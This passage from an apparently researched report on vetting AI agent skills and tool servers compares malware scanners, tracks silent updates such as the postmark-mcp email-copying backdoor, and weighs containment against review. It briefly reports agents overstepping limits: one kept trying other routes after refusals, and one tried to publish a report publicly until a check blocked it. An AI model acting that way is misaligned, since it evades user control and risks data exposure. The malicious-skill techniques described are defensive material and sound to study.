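| Cisco's scanner, any alert | Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | 91% | 55% | 3,680 |
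| Cisco's scanner with a small language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | 85% | 67% | 4,450 |
| Patterns, sandbox and language models together | Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | 85% | 8% | 580 |
| Cisco's scanner, serious alerts only | Wang and colleagues | 839 / 545 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 74 |
| SkillFortify | Wang and colleagues | 839 / 545 | 25% | 50% | 3,320 |
| Word-based classifier | Wang and colleagues | 839 / 545 | 96% | 62% | 4,170 |
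| Language-model judge | *SkillVetBench* | 78 / 22 | 100% | 0% | 33 |

Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one study and 2.5% in another. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a flag, while Wang and colleagues counted only alerts rated high or critical and scanned only each skill's main instructions. The test skills also differed. A company buying a scanner therefore needs to know which settings produced the advertised figure.

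Much of the trouble with automated screening comes from false alarms on unfamiliar harmless skills. The word-based classifier flagged 9% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources, but 62% when the test skills came from new sources. It still caught nearly all the malicious ones, partly because it flagged so much. A company that writes its own skills could have the same problem if those skills don't resemble the public ones used to train the scanner.

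The two best results come from small tests. The combined system was tested on only 60 harmless skills, so its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. The language-model judge made no mistakes, but its test included only 22 harmless skills, so its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 15%. At that rate, checking its flags in the invented catalogue would take about 1,000 hours instead of 33.

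A scanner can also do worse on a test its developers didn't build. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, scored above 0.98 with the strongest models in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduces a set of 5,520 test cases built by the scanner's own developers. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), the same scanner averaged 0.83 across five models. Some of that gap may come from including weaker models in the average, and the first test's scoring was also more lenient.

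Detection also depends on how a scanner uses its language model. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 1,650 files, 9.1% of them malicious. The paper's own system, which uses a lightweight filter to choose which files to send to a model, caught about 77% of the malicious files. A rival that sent every file to the same model caught 18% and made three times as many calls. With its language model switched off, NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught none of Wang and colleagues' malicious test skills. With GPT-5.4, it caught 99.1% of the malicious skills in *From Instructions to Exploits*, though with lower precision than its competitors.

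A fairer way to compare scanners is to set each one to catch the same share of malicious tools and then count false alarms. *SkillScreen* (2026) does this at 99% recall. That suits a first check because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a tool the scanner missed.

#### ClawHub's scanners compared with people

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers, who did not see the scanners' results, judged whether each of 180 skills raised a concern that a person should examine, which is a lower bar than being malicious. They then discussed their disagreements.

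ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged, with 67% precision. VirusTotal caught 25% with 51% precision, and the pattern scanner caught 22% with 75% precision. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. These rates may not hold for the whole marketplace, because the sample came from only 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archived copy.

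Even so, the marketplace has too many flagged skills for a small team to check. At least one of the three scanners flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered by June 2026. At 20 minutes each, checking those flagged skills would take about 8,050 hours, or nearly a year's work for five reviewers. ClawHub had also almost doubled in size in the previous three months, though its growth was slowing.

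### Will cheap AI review make tiers unnecessary?

One view is that automated screening will soon give every integration what now counts as a full review, so nobody will need to rank them. An AI model can read a short skill in seconds, and ClawHub already has a language model judge every skill it lists. *Securing the AI Agent* found that a better model improved detection with no other change to the scanner, so screening should improve as models do. Some of the poor results came from small models, such as the one Truong-Le and colleagues used with Cisco's scanner.

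This argument is largely convincing for skills that consist only of text and code. Running all 20,000 tools in the invented catalogue for five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours of computer time, or less than four days on 20 machines. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing expensive for a whole registry, but its cost should fall as agents become cheaper. Models can also check one another's flags before a person sees them. A company whose lowest tier held only text-and-code skills would have little reason to rank them before scanning.

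However, test collections contain attacks that somebody has already found. Attackers can try a public scanner on their own work before they publish it, so the scanner may catch a smaller share of new attacks than of those in the collections. In November 2026 the security company AIR found a malicious skill still listed on the marketplace skills.sh with three passed audits, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Three passes are much weaker evidence than they seem if the scanners all miss the same kinds of attack.

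AI review also can't find dangers outside the material it receives. No scan of Context.ai's product would have found the malware on an employee's computer that probably led to the company's breach. An AI system could test a supplier's defences or read its security records, but only with the supplier's permission, and few suppliers will grant that to every small customer.

A scanner can send test requests to a remote tool server or to the outside services that many skills use, but it can't detect whether they keep a copy of the data or pass it to someone else.

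Tools can also change after a scan. Constantin's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) describes a harmless test skill, published by AIR, that every scanner AIR tried marked as safe, although AIR could still change what the skill told agents to do. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, citing research by Zenity Labs, reports that attackers have cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. Scanning is cheap enough for a marketplace to repeat every day, which helps, but a rescan only catches changes in the material it covers.

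Better scanners would also mostly strengthen the part of the system that already has the most protection. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, mapped existing defences for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and found that most concentrate on the tools, with persistent gaps in protection for the AI application that runs the tools, the network connections and the supply chain.

AI review could still let some companies do without tiers. Suppose AI does 15 of the 20 hours of work in a full review, leaving a person five hours to question the supplier, cut permissions and make the decision. The hypothetical company with 500 integrations could then review them all once with about 1.5 reviewers working for a year, instead of six. A company with only half a reviewer's time would still have to choose which suppliers to question.

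## When must an approved integration be reviewed again?

An approval can go out of date because the integration, its supplier, or the company's use of it has changed. The supplier may release a new version, or the integration may request wider permissions. An integration that runs on the supplier's own machines can also change without a release that customers would see. The supplier may sell or abandon the product, or an attacker may get into the supplier's systems, as happened at SolarWinds and Drift. The integration's reachable loss can also rise while the integration stays the same, for example if an employee moves the company's contracts into a folder that a note-taking tool could already read.

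### A tool server that turned harmful in an update

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. In September 2025 someone copied the code of its official tool server and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on the package store npm. According to Koi, which found the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of outgoing email to an address at the developer's domain. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the change to version 1.0.16.

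The harmful version of postmark-mcp appeared about two days after the first version. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful one to 17 September. Koi nevertheless presents the case as one of trust built up over time, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious.

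The scale is uncertain too. Koi, which sells software monitoring, reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that 20% of these were in use, at about 300 organisations, which would have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, and one organisation can download a package many times. The version 1.0.18 code that Snyk published also has the extra line in only one of the two tools that send email.

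Postmark said it had never published its tool server on npm, so a check of the supplier's identity at the first review should have stopped this package. The update is still worth studying because a genuine supplier's employee, or an intruder, could add the same line to a genuine product.

Snyk found no other notable difference between the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. The tools kept their names, descriptions and inputs, so a company that compared only those would have missed the change. The program also reported its version to AI applications as 1.0.0, even in release 1.0.18. Comparing the code files would have shown the new line.

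A company could also have avoided the harmful version by *pinning*, which means keeping the installed version until someone approves an update. Snyk published its warning on 25 September, eight days after the harmful release, so a company that waited ten days before installing any new version would probably have seen the warning first. The developer had deleted the package from npm before the warning, when Koi asked for an explanation, but installed copies kept working.

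### A tool that changed hands without an update

AgreeTo was a meeting scheduler that ran inside Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Microsoft reviewed and listed it in December 2022. Koi explains that an Outlook add-in of this kind is essentially a web address, and that Outlook loads whatever that address serves each time a user opens the add-in.

The developer later abandoned the project, and its address on Vercel's hosting service became available to claim. An attacker claimed it and put up a fake Microsoft login page, which Outlook showed to AgreeTo's users. Koi got into the attacker's poorly protected records and found more than 4,000 victims. The attacker had not submitted anything to Microsoft. Microsoft had approved the scheduler to read and change email, and the add-in still had that permission, although the attacker seems to have used only the login page.

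There had been public warning signs. The developer last updated a companion browser extension in May 2023. By July 2024, the product's own domain had expired and users were asking in reviews whether the app had been abandoned. Google removed the browser extension in February 2025, but the Outlook add-in stayed in Microsoft's store.

### How often do tool servers change?

Kraishan's census, published in September 2026, covered the whole official MCP registry, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote address with those of the previous version. At least one of these had changed for 51.1% of the servers. For 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed but the server's identifiers did not. The remote address moved to a different host for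 370 servers (4.2%).

Most silent changes were probably harmless. Any rewritten description counts as a silent change, even if the only edit was to fix a typo, and about 90% of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description. The redirects deserve more attention because a user who connected before the move gets no notice of it, and the registry records nothing that would distinguish a routine change of hosting company from a takeover. Kraishan thinks most of the redirects were routine.

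Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity weakness in their code. Kraishan suspects that careless development causes both. The comparison also doesn't adjust for code size, and larger servers have more findings. Frequent silent changes are still a useful warning sign, because anyone can see them without reading the code.

#### Correcting for false alarms

Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers, and 11.14% had at least one high-severity finding. To estimate how many findings were correct, Kraishan checked 294 by hand, 42 from each of seven classes of weakness, and multiplied each class's share by its measured precision.

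| High-severity weakness | Servers flagged | Correct in the hand check | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Passes the caller's token to another service | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| Builds commands from unchecked input | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |

The corrected shares add up to about 7.6%. An eighth class, tool poisoning, produced no findings, though the scanner would miss disguised instructions. The 7.6% is probably a low estimate, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the weaknesses the scanner missed. Kraishan also inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two had a real problem. One person did all the labelling.

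The same figures can help a company decide which alerts should reopen a review. If a scan flags an updated server for passing on the caller's token, the alert is probably right. Alerts about unchecked commands are wrong about five times in six, so Kraishan recommends having software trace where the input goes before a person looks at the alert.

### Can past changes predict future ones?

Bharti followed the same registry for 88.6 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, and found that three-quarters of its servers never changed. This is compatible with the census, whose 51.1% figure excludes servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed in the census are 21% of the whole registry.

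Bharti's software checked the registry every four hours and saved a copy whenever something had changed, which produced 120 snapshots. It computed two hashes for each server, one of the whole entry and one of the description alone. Of the 18,748 servers with enough snapshots, 75.2% kept the same entry throughout. The 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of the 15,805 changes.

Because the changes are so concentrated, an average rate is a poor basis for an expiry date. On a typical day about 1.47% of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

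1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share was about 12% because the same servers kept changing. A company that relied on the average would re-check most servers far too early and the most frequently changed ones too late.

One alternative is to re-check the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes during the first 44 days and checking which changed afterwards, then repeated the test with a 60-day starting period. Re-checking the top 5% caught 26% to 29% of the known servers whose entries later changed in any way. For changes to descriptions, which a scanner of registry text has to read again, it caught only about 20%.

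Past changes help predict future ones. In a separate comparison of the oldest servers, 13.8% of those with an earlier description change had another, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But only about 5% of servers had an earlier description change. Out of 1,000 known servers, about seven of the 50 with an earlier change would change again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change. Reviewing only those 50 would therefore cover about a fifth of the servers that will change. Adding more servers to the review list doesn't help much, because the change records don't show which of the other 950 are more likely to change.

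The ranking also can't include servers that don't exist yet, and these made up about half of the servers that changed. When those servers are counted, the top 5% of the ranking included only 9% to 12% of the servers whose descriptions changed.

Servers change most often when they are new. In one group that Bharti could follow from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A company that approves a server in its first week should plan to review it again two or three months later, even if nothing else triggers a review.

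#### Re-checking when the text changes

Bharti recommends storing a hash of the reviewed text with each verdict and re-checking the server as soon as the hash changes. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have meant about 39 checks a day. A regular sweep of the whole registry would cover new servers and anything else the hash comparison missed. Sweeping 18,966 servers would take about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly.

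If each check took a person 20 minutes, checking the 39 descriptions that change each day would take 13 hours, which two people could manage. A weekly sweep would take 900 hours a day, so software has to do it, as in ClawHub's daily rescans.

Bharti also runs a commercial scanner and examined its stored verdicts. Of 18,543 verdicts, 747 (4%) concerned a description that was no longer published, and only 13 of those had also passed their expiry date, so relying on expiry dates alone would have missed nearly all of them. About half of the 747 had been out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A reviewer should therefore record exactly which copy they examined. Outsiders can't check these counts, and Bharti has a commercial interest in frequent re-checking, but the main recommendation is based on registry data that others can reanalyse.

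The study's most important limitation is that it examined registry entries, not the tools themselves. The registry caps a description at 100 characters, and the tool descriptions the server gives the model may be quite different. The study would count a server as never having changed if it changed all its tools but kept the same registry description.

### Changes behind an unchanged entry

Tools change much more than short descriptions do. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 past versions of 515 tool servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, so a first review would be out of date for more than half of them. The two studies cover different servers and periods, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

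Updates that aren't malicious can also make models worse at completing tasks. Liu and colleagues had a language model alter 123 servers as real developers do, such as by adding tools or changing the tools' inputs. GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell by 13.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. A repeat review should therefore include a few ordinary tasks as well as a search for malicious code.

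Pinning a server to one version doesn't always keep its behaviour fixed. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 pinned servers eleven times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed. Three were weather tools whose content had legitimately updated. A fourth, which recommends Amazon cloud documentation, gradually came to give completely different answers. The other three changed after a reinstall because they depended on an unpinned package, and its new version worded error messages differently. None of these changes appeared malicious, but a harmful change could also arrive through an unpinned package, so a company that pins a server should also pin the packages it depends on.

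### Triggers a deployer could use

Platforms catch some of these changes. OpenAI once locked the names, inputs and descriptions of a published app's tools until the developer resubmitted the app, according to guidelines quoted in the forum post *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. OpenAI now scans published tool servers daily. Changed tool definitions and new tools must pass automated checks before users get them, and users keep the old definition in the meantime. To move a server to a different host, a developer must submit a new plugin, which should prevent unreviewed redirects like those in the census.

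However, OpenAI stores only the definition, and tool calls still go to the developer's live server. If the developer changes the server's code but not the definition, the change takes effect without a review. Connectors in Anthropic's directory have the same gap, although Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews" in its directory policy. Plugins are easier to control because they consist of files. If a new version fails review or is still waiting for a reviewer, Anthropic keeps distributing the last published version.

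A deployer therefore needs its own triggers, which could include these:

| Change | How the company can notice it | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of installed code | Pin the version and compare the files before updating | Read the differences and question any new address, credential or permission |
| New tool, description or input | Compare the live tool list with a stored hash every day | Screen the new text and block the tool until it passes |
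| Remote address on a different host | Compare the address with the approved one | Disconnect until a known contact at the supplier confirms the move |
| New owner or abandoned product | Watch for a sale, a new maintainer, an expired domain or a long silence | Repeat the supplier check or remove the tool |
| Wider permissions | Require an administrator's consent for new scopes | Estimate reachable loss again and reset the tier |
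| Break-in at the supplier | Follow the supplier's notices and security news | Revoke its tokens first, then review it |
| New data or tools on the company's side | Record what each assistant can reach | Check the combination again |

Few of these changes call for another 20-hour review. A person should read every change to an integration with a large reachable loss, but a scan is usually enough for low-tier tools. A new host or owner is an exception, because the earlier supplier check may not apply to whoever now controls the integration.

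A server that vanishes from the registry and comes back usually doesn't need a new review. Bharti recorded 778 such cases, and the entry was identical in about 95% of them. The company should check the entry if it returns with different text.

Updating in batches also saves time. If the invented company's 500 integrations changed at the registry's typical rate, it would have about seven changed entries a day, or 220 a month. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 37 hours a month. If the company pinned its versions and updated once a month, only about 60 servers would have changed, and it could review all of a server's changes together by comparing it with the approved version. At ten minutes per server, that would take ten hours a month. The company's own integrations might change more or less often than the average registry entry, and a month's changes to a busy server could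 take longer to read.

Waiting a month is risky because some updates fix flaws that attackers already know about. The company should install urgent security fixes as soon as it has done a quick comparison of the old and new code. It can't delay updates to a remote server, because the supplier decides when every customer moves to the new code.

### Changes that no outside check can detect

For remote servers, a company can test behaviour directly. Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to many test requests at the time of approval, then repeating a secret, random selection of them later. If a change affects a share *φ* of possible requests, the chance that at least one of *m* random requests reveals it is

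1 − (1 − *φ*)ᵐ

With 64 test requests, a company would have about a 96% chance of noticing a change that affects 5% of requests, but only a 47% chance if it affects 1%. The company has to keep the selection secret because a hostile server could otherwise return the old answers to the test requests and new ones to everything else. The tests also have to be safe to repeat, so they suit tools that only read data, or copies of tools running in a sandbox.

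Chen and colleagues tried this with an AI agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with altered versions. Wrong values from the altered tools got into 15 tasks without the check and nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose changes no test request had reached. The agent was still recorded as completing every task, so its success rate did not reveal the errors.

Test requests, however many, would have missed the change in postmark-mcp. In the code that Snyk published, a successful call returns a confirmation and a message number, neither of which shows the blind copy. The customer's email logs could show the extra recipient, and both Koi and Snyk advised users to search them. Such logs can reveal what an integration does in the customer's systems, but not what happens in the supplier's.

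A supplier could start keeping customers' data for longer, let a new subcontractor read it or train a model on it without changing the integration's responses. If an intruder copies the supplier's stored tokens, customers might see no change until the intruder uses them. Customers then depend on the supplier to notice and disclose the problem, and the supplier may not know about it. Context.ai did not learn until April 2026 that its users' tokens had probably been stolen, so a customer who asked in March whether the tokens were safe could have been given a wrong answer in good faith.

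## What limits the damage from tools that were barely reviewed?

Okta, which sells login software, was a Drift customer and had no more warning of the August 2025 attack than other customers. The attackers tried to use one of Okta's tokens to reach its Salesforce data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that this failed because Okta had set Salesforce to refuse connections from unfamiliar internet addresses. The security company Zscaler had no such restriction. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, the attackers copied Zscaler customers' contact details, licence information and text from some support cases.

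Okta's restriction is a form of containment, and it worked even though Okta didn't know Salesloft had a problem. The table shows what this and similar measures would have changed in two intrusions. Apart from the experiences of Okta and Zscaler, the entries are inferences from published accounts, not investigators' findings.

| Measure | Context.ai and Vercel | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Would probably have blocked the employee's grant | No change, because customers had approved Drift |
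| Narrow permissions | The token might have opened a few files instead of a whole account | Less data lost, if Drift could work without support cases |
| Short-lived tokens | Would have helped if the token expired before the attacker used it | A fair chance of interrupting the theft |
| Tokens tied to known addresses | Would probably have blocked the token, if Google allowed the restriction | Blocked the attack on Okta |
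| Isolated execution | Would have kept the token off Context.ai's servers, if the suite had run on Vercel's own | Little change, because Drift ran on Salesloft's systems |
| Limits on where data can go | Little change | Little change, because the data left directly from Salesforce |
| Human confirmation | No change, because a stolen token bypasses the prompt | No change, for the same reason |
| Logging and quick revocation | Could have ended the access, if Context.ai had warned its users in March | Could have prevented the main theft, if an early alert had gone off |
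| Removal of unused integrations | Would have helped if the employee no longer used the suite | Would have protected Zscaler |

### Approved lists and narrow permissions

An *approved list* names the integrations that staff may connect, and software blocks everything else. The block has to apply at the moment of connection. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that the attackers who reached Vercel exploited a "definition gap", because Context.ai was never one of Vercel's vendors. A Google Workspace setting that refused unlisted apps would have caught Context.ai, whereas a list that only the purchasing department consulted would have missed it.

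For tool servers, the list should also cover individual functions. CIS recommends blocking new capabilities by default, so that a server approved for three tools can't add a fourth without approval. Someone then has to answer employees' requests. If 200 employees each ask for two tools a year and each request takes half an hour, that is 200 hours of work a year. If answers take weeks, some employees will probably connect the tool through a personal account, where the company can't see it.

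Narrow permissions limit what an approved tool can do, but they can only be as narrow as the connected service allows. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a GitHub tool server whose users gave it blanket access to their repositories. A malicious tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Limiting access to a single repository would have prevented this but broken any task that needed two.

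AI applications can make permissions broader than users intend. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who clicks "Always Allow" when an agent searches a sales folder. The agent can then use the same tool to search every other folder. Their program, ConLeash, records which data the user approved, how sensitive it was, where the results could go, and whether the tool could change anything. It allows calls within those limits and prompts the user again for any others.

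In 50 real sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted standing permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them. Li and colleagues assumed that the tool servers were not malicious, so these results apply to agents that overreach rather than to hostile tools.

### Making stolen tokens useless

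Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. The NSA notes that the core MCP specification doesn't require tokens to expire or companies to replace them. Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift, reported that attackers first logged in to its Salesforce data at 22:14 on 12 August and began the main theft at 11:11 on 17 August. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its integrations every week. A weekly replacement on a random schedule would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the first login and the main theft.

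That estimate assumes the attackers couldn't steal the replacement token from Drift and wouldn't have hurried. The main theft took just over three minutes, so even a token that lasts an hour can give attackers enough time.

Okta's address restriction doesn't depend on timing, but it takes more work. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that setting one up can take days or weeks of testing. Okta also had to route all its employees' connections through a network with fixed addresses, and many services don't offer the restriction. Another method, DPoP, ties a token to the program that requested it, so the token doesn't work on an attacker's machine. Neither method would stop an attacker who sends requests from inside the supplier's systems.

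### Isolation and limits on sending data

A company can limit the damage by running a tool in a sandbox that has access only to chosen files and network addresses. Sandboxing can also reduce interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting its coding agent, Claude Code, act without asking inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. But a sandbox protects only if it is configured well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

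A sandbox on a laptop doesn't protect tokens that a supplier keeps on its own servers. To protect those tokens, the customer would have to run the supplier's product and maintain the servers itself. Context.ai's business product works this way, and *Security Update* reports that the incident didn't affect it.

Limits on where data can go are useful against mistakes and misled agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where a report failed to upload to an internal drive. Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it. A company can enforce such limits only on data that passes through something it controls. The limits also block some legitimate transfers, such as sending a file to a new client.

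### Do people read confirmation prompts?

People approve most permission prompts, even for dangerous commands. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

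People might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment. Anthropic also used the study to promote *auto mode*, an automated check in which a model judges each action. That check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed six that people caught, so adding human review after the check would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

Reports of real damage also suggest that prompts often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that harmed users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, sometimes because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

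Strict permission prompts can leave a company with less control. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Both examples involve people using an approved tool, so they are only indirect evidence about employees who connect unapproved ones.

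Confirmation prompts can be more useful if a company uses fewer of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing users whether an action is recoverable and requiring extra confirmation if it isn't. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to read some of what they are asked to approve. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger.

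Refusing one request may not be enough either. One practitioner in the study refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other routes. The company should block the outcome it wants to avoid, such as deleting a database, not just one command.

Automated checks have limits too. Li and colleagues argue that a model's judgments are too opaque and inconsistent to be the only protection for safety-critical actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That is compatible with the experiment, because reviewing one important change is different from dismissing the fiftieth prompt of the day.

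### Noticing, revoking and removing

Logs limit damage only if somebody acts on them in time. The attackers connected to Cloudflare's data from an unfamiliar address more than four days before the main theft. An alert on that first login, followed by revocation within a day or two, would probably have prevented most of the loss. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after the theft, and Cloudflare learned of the problem three days after that. Cloudflare then had to search the stolen text for secrets, and it replaced the 104 access tokens it found for its own services.

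Cloudflare warns that logs of traffic between suppliers are hard to collect. The NSA found that many tool server implementations keep minimal logs or none. Revoking access also disrupts work. Cloudflare disconnected every outside integration from Salesforce, then reconnected them one by one with new secrets.

Removing unused integrations takes much less work, but is easy to put off. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July 2025 for unrelated reasons. It left the Drift token active while it checked that nothing still used it, and planned to retire the token by the end of August. The attackers used the token before then. A company in that position could disable the token on the day it stops using the tool, and restore it if something breaks.

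### Containment first or review first?

Supporters of containment argue that a review can't foresee a later break-in. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had "passed our security questionnaire", along with probably hundreds of others. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) argues that customers should assume attackers will get hold of their tokens. Okta's controls also held in a second attack that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from the software company Gainsight. On this view, review is a useful supplement, but the main protection should work even if the reviewer was wrong. Okta sells some of the products that provide such protection, though its results in the two attacks don't depend on that.

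The main argument for putting review first is that many useful tools need broad access. An assistant that answers email has to read email, and a sales tool has to read customer records. In *The modern attack chain* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security, Rajan Kapoor of the security company Material Security points out that AI agents increasingly use OAuth grants to read mail and files much as attackers do. Cutting that access would remove the reason for connecting the tool. On this argument, containment would be weakest where the possible loss is largest, so the company would have to rely on choosing trustworthy suppliers and examining them closely.

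Containment does have the limits this argument describes, but it doesn't follow that review can make up for them. A reviewer would probably have approved SolarWinds too. A tool that needs broad access also may not need every part of it. A mail assistant may need to read every message, but it doesn't need a token that works from any IP address, and it may not need permission to send without approval. Drift needed wide access to Okta's sales data, and the IP address restriction still protected it.

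The containment-first position also depends on some review. Okta requires important suppliers to support address restrictions, central login and detailed logs, and somebody has to check that they do. Okta also tiers its requirements by the sensitivity of the data.

The two approaches can be used together. Suppose, for example, that a calendar tool and a mail assistant each have a 2% yearly chance of compromise, and that a full review would prevent 30% of compromises.

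| | Calendar tool | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without limits | $200,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Loss with limits | $10,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss prevented by the limits | $3,800 | $6,000 |
| Further loss prevented by a full review | $60 | $7,200 |

With the limits in place, a full review of the calendar tool would prevent almost no further damage. For the mail assistant, review prevents slightly more damage than the limits do, and the company should use both. Rostamzadeh and colleagues take a similar approach to attacks on MCP, naming for each attack the earliest point where a defence could stop it and a fallback in case that defence fails.

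### Tiers that cap permissions

A company can defend giving a tool little review if the tool is technically unable to cause a large loss. It is much harder to defend if the tool merely seems unimportant. A tier should therefore set the most that its members can do, as well as how closely somebody reviews them. Anthropic's "Community" label, for example, leaves a connector's access almost unchanged, so it doesn't work as a cap. A hypothetical company might use these tiers:

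| Tier | The most a tool can do | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Read public information or named files, run in a sandbox, and send nothing outside the company | Screening |
| Middle | Read and change one team's records, with a token that works only from the supplier's addresses | Screening and an hour's check of permissions and supplier |
| High | Read whole mailboxes, change live systems or send messages outside | Full review and every limit that still lets the tool work |

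The cap also helps when a tool's job changes. NSA gives the example of a weather server that somebody might deploy without restrictions and later use to process sensitive data about people at a location. Under the invented scheme, the server couldn't open that data until the company moved the server to a higher tier and did the extra review. Suppliers would also have a reason to offer versions of their tools that fit the low tier, because customers could approve them faster.

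This fits the advice in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the guidance recommends starting AI agents on "clearly defined low-risk tasks" and expanding gradually.

A cap can fail if somebody has saved a password in a folder that a low-tier tool can read. After its support cases were stolen, Cloudflare searched them for access tokens, using software that recognises their patterns. A company can run the same kind of search before an attack and remove what it finds.

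Even if the company caps the loss each tool can cause, losses can add up across the tier. If it had 480 low-tier tools and each could cause a loss of $5,000, the total could reach $2.4 million. The company should also limit what the tools can access collectively, for example by keeping most of them out of any shared file store.

### Sharing the cost of a review

Companies can also pay for a review once and share the result. The best-known example is a SOC 2 report. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that an accounting firm examines a supplier's security practices and reports on whether they meet a standard, and that these reports can decide whether the supplier wins a contract with a large customer. If 700 customers each spent 20 hours reviewing the same supplier, they would spend 14,000 hours in total. A shared audit could take 400 hours, one thirty-fifth of that time.

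The customers would also share its mistakes. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer deepdelver accused the compliance company Delve of faking evidence and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies this. One of its founders said in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers, so if the accusation is true, many companies may have relied on worthless reports.

TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Delve handled certification for Context.ai and for LiteLLM, and that attackers later put malware in LiteLLM's open-source code. Companies with sound audits also have breaches, so neither breach proves that the audits were faulty.

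Even an honest audit covers only the supplier's practices over a past period, so it can't rule out a later infection on an employee's laptop. It also doesn't cover the permissions each customer gives the supplier, such as the "Allow All" grant at Vercel.

Customers can also share the work of containment. Okta and other members of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, are developing IPSIE, a standard for business software that covers central login, security alerts between applications and token revocation. If suppliers adopt it, a small customer could ask for one standard instead of negotiating each control, and could cut off a stolen token across all its connected applications at once.
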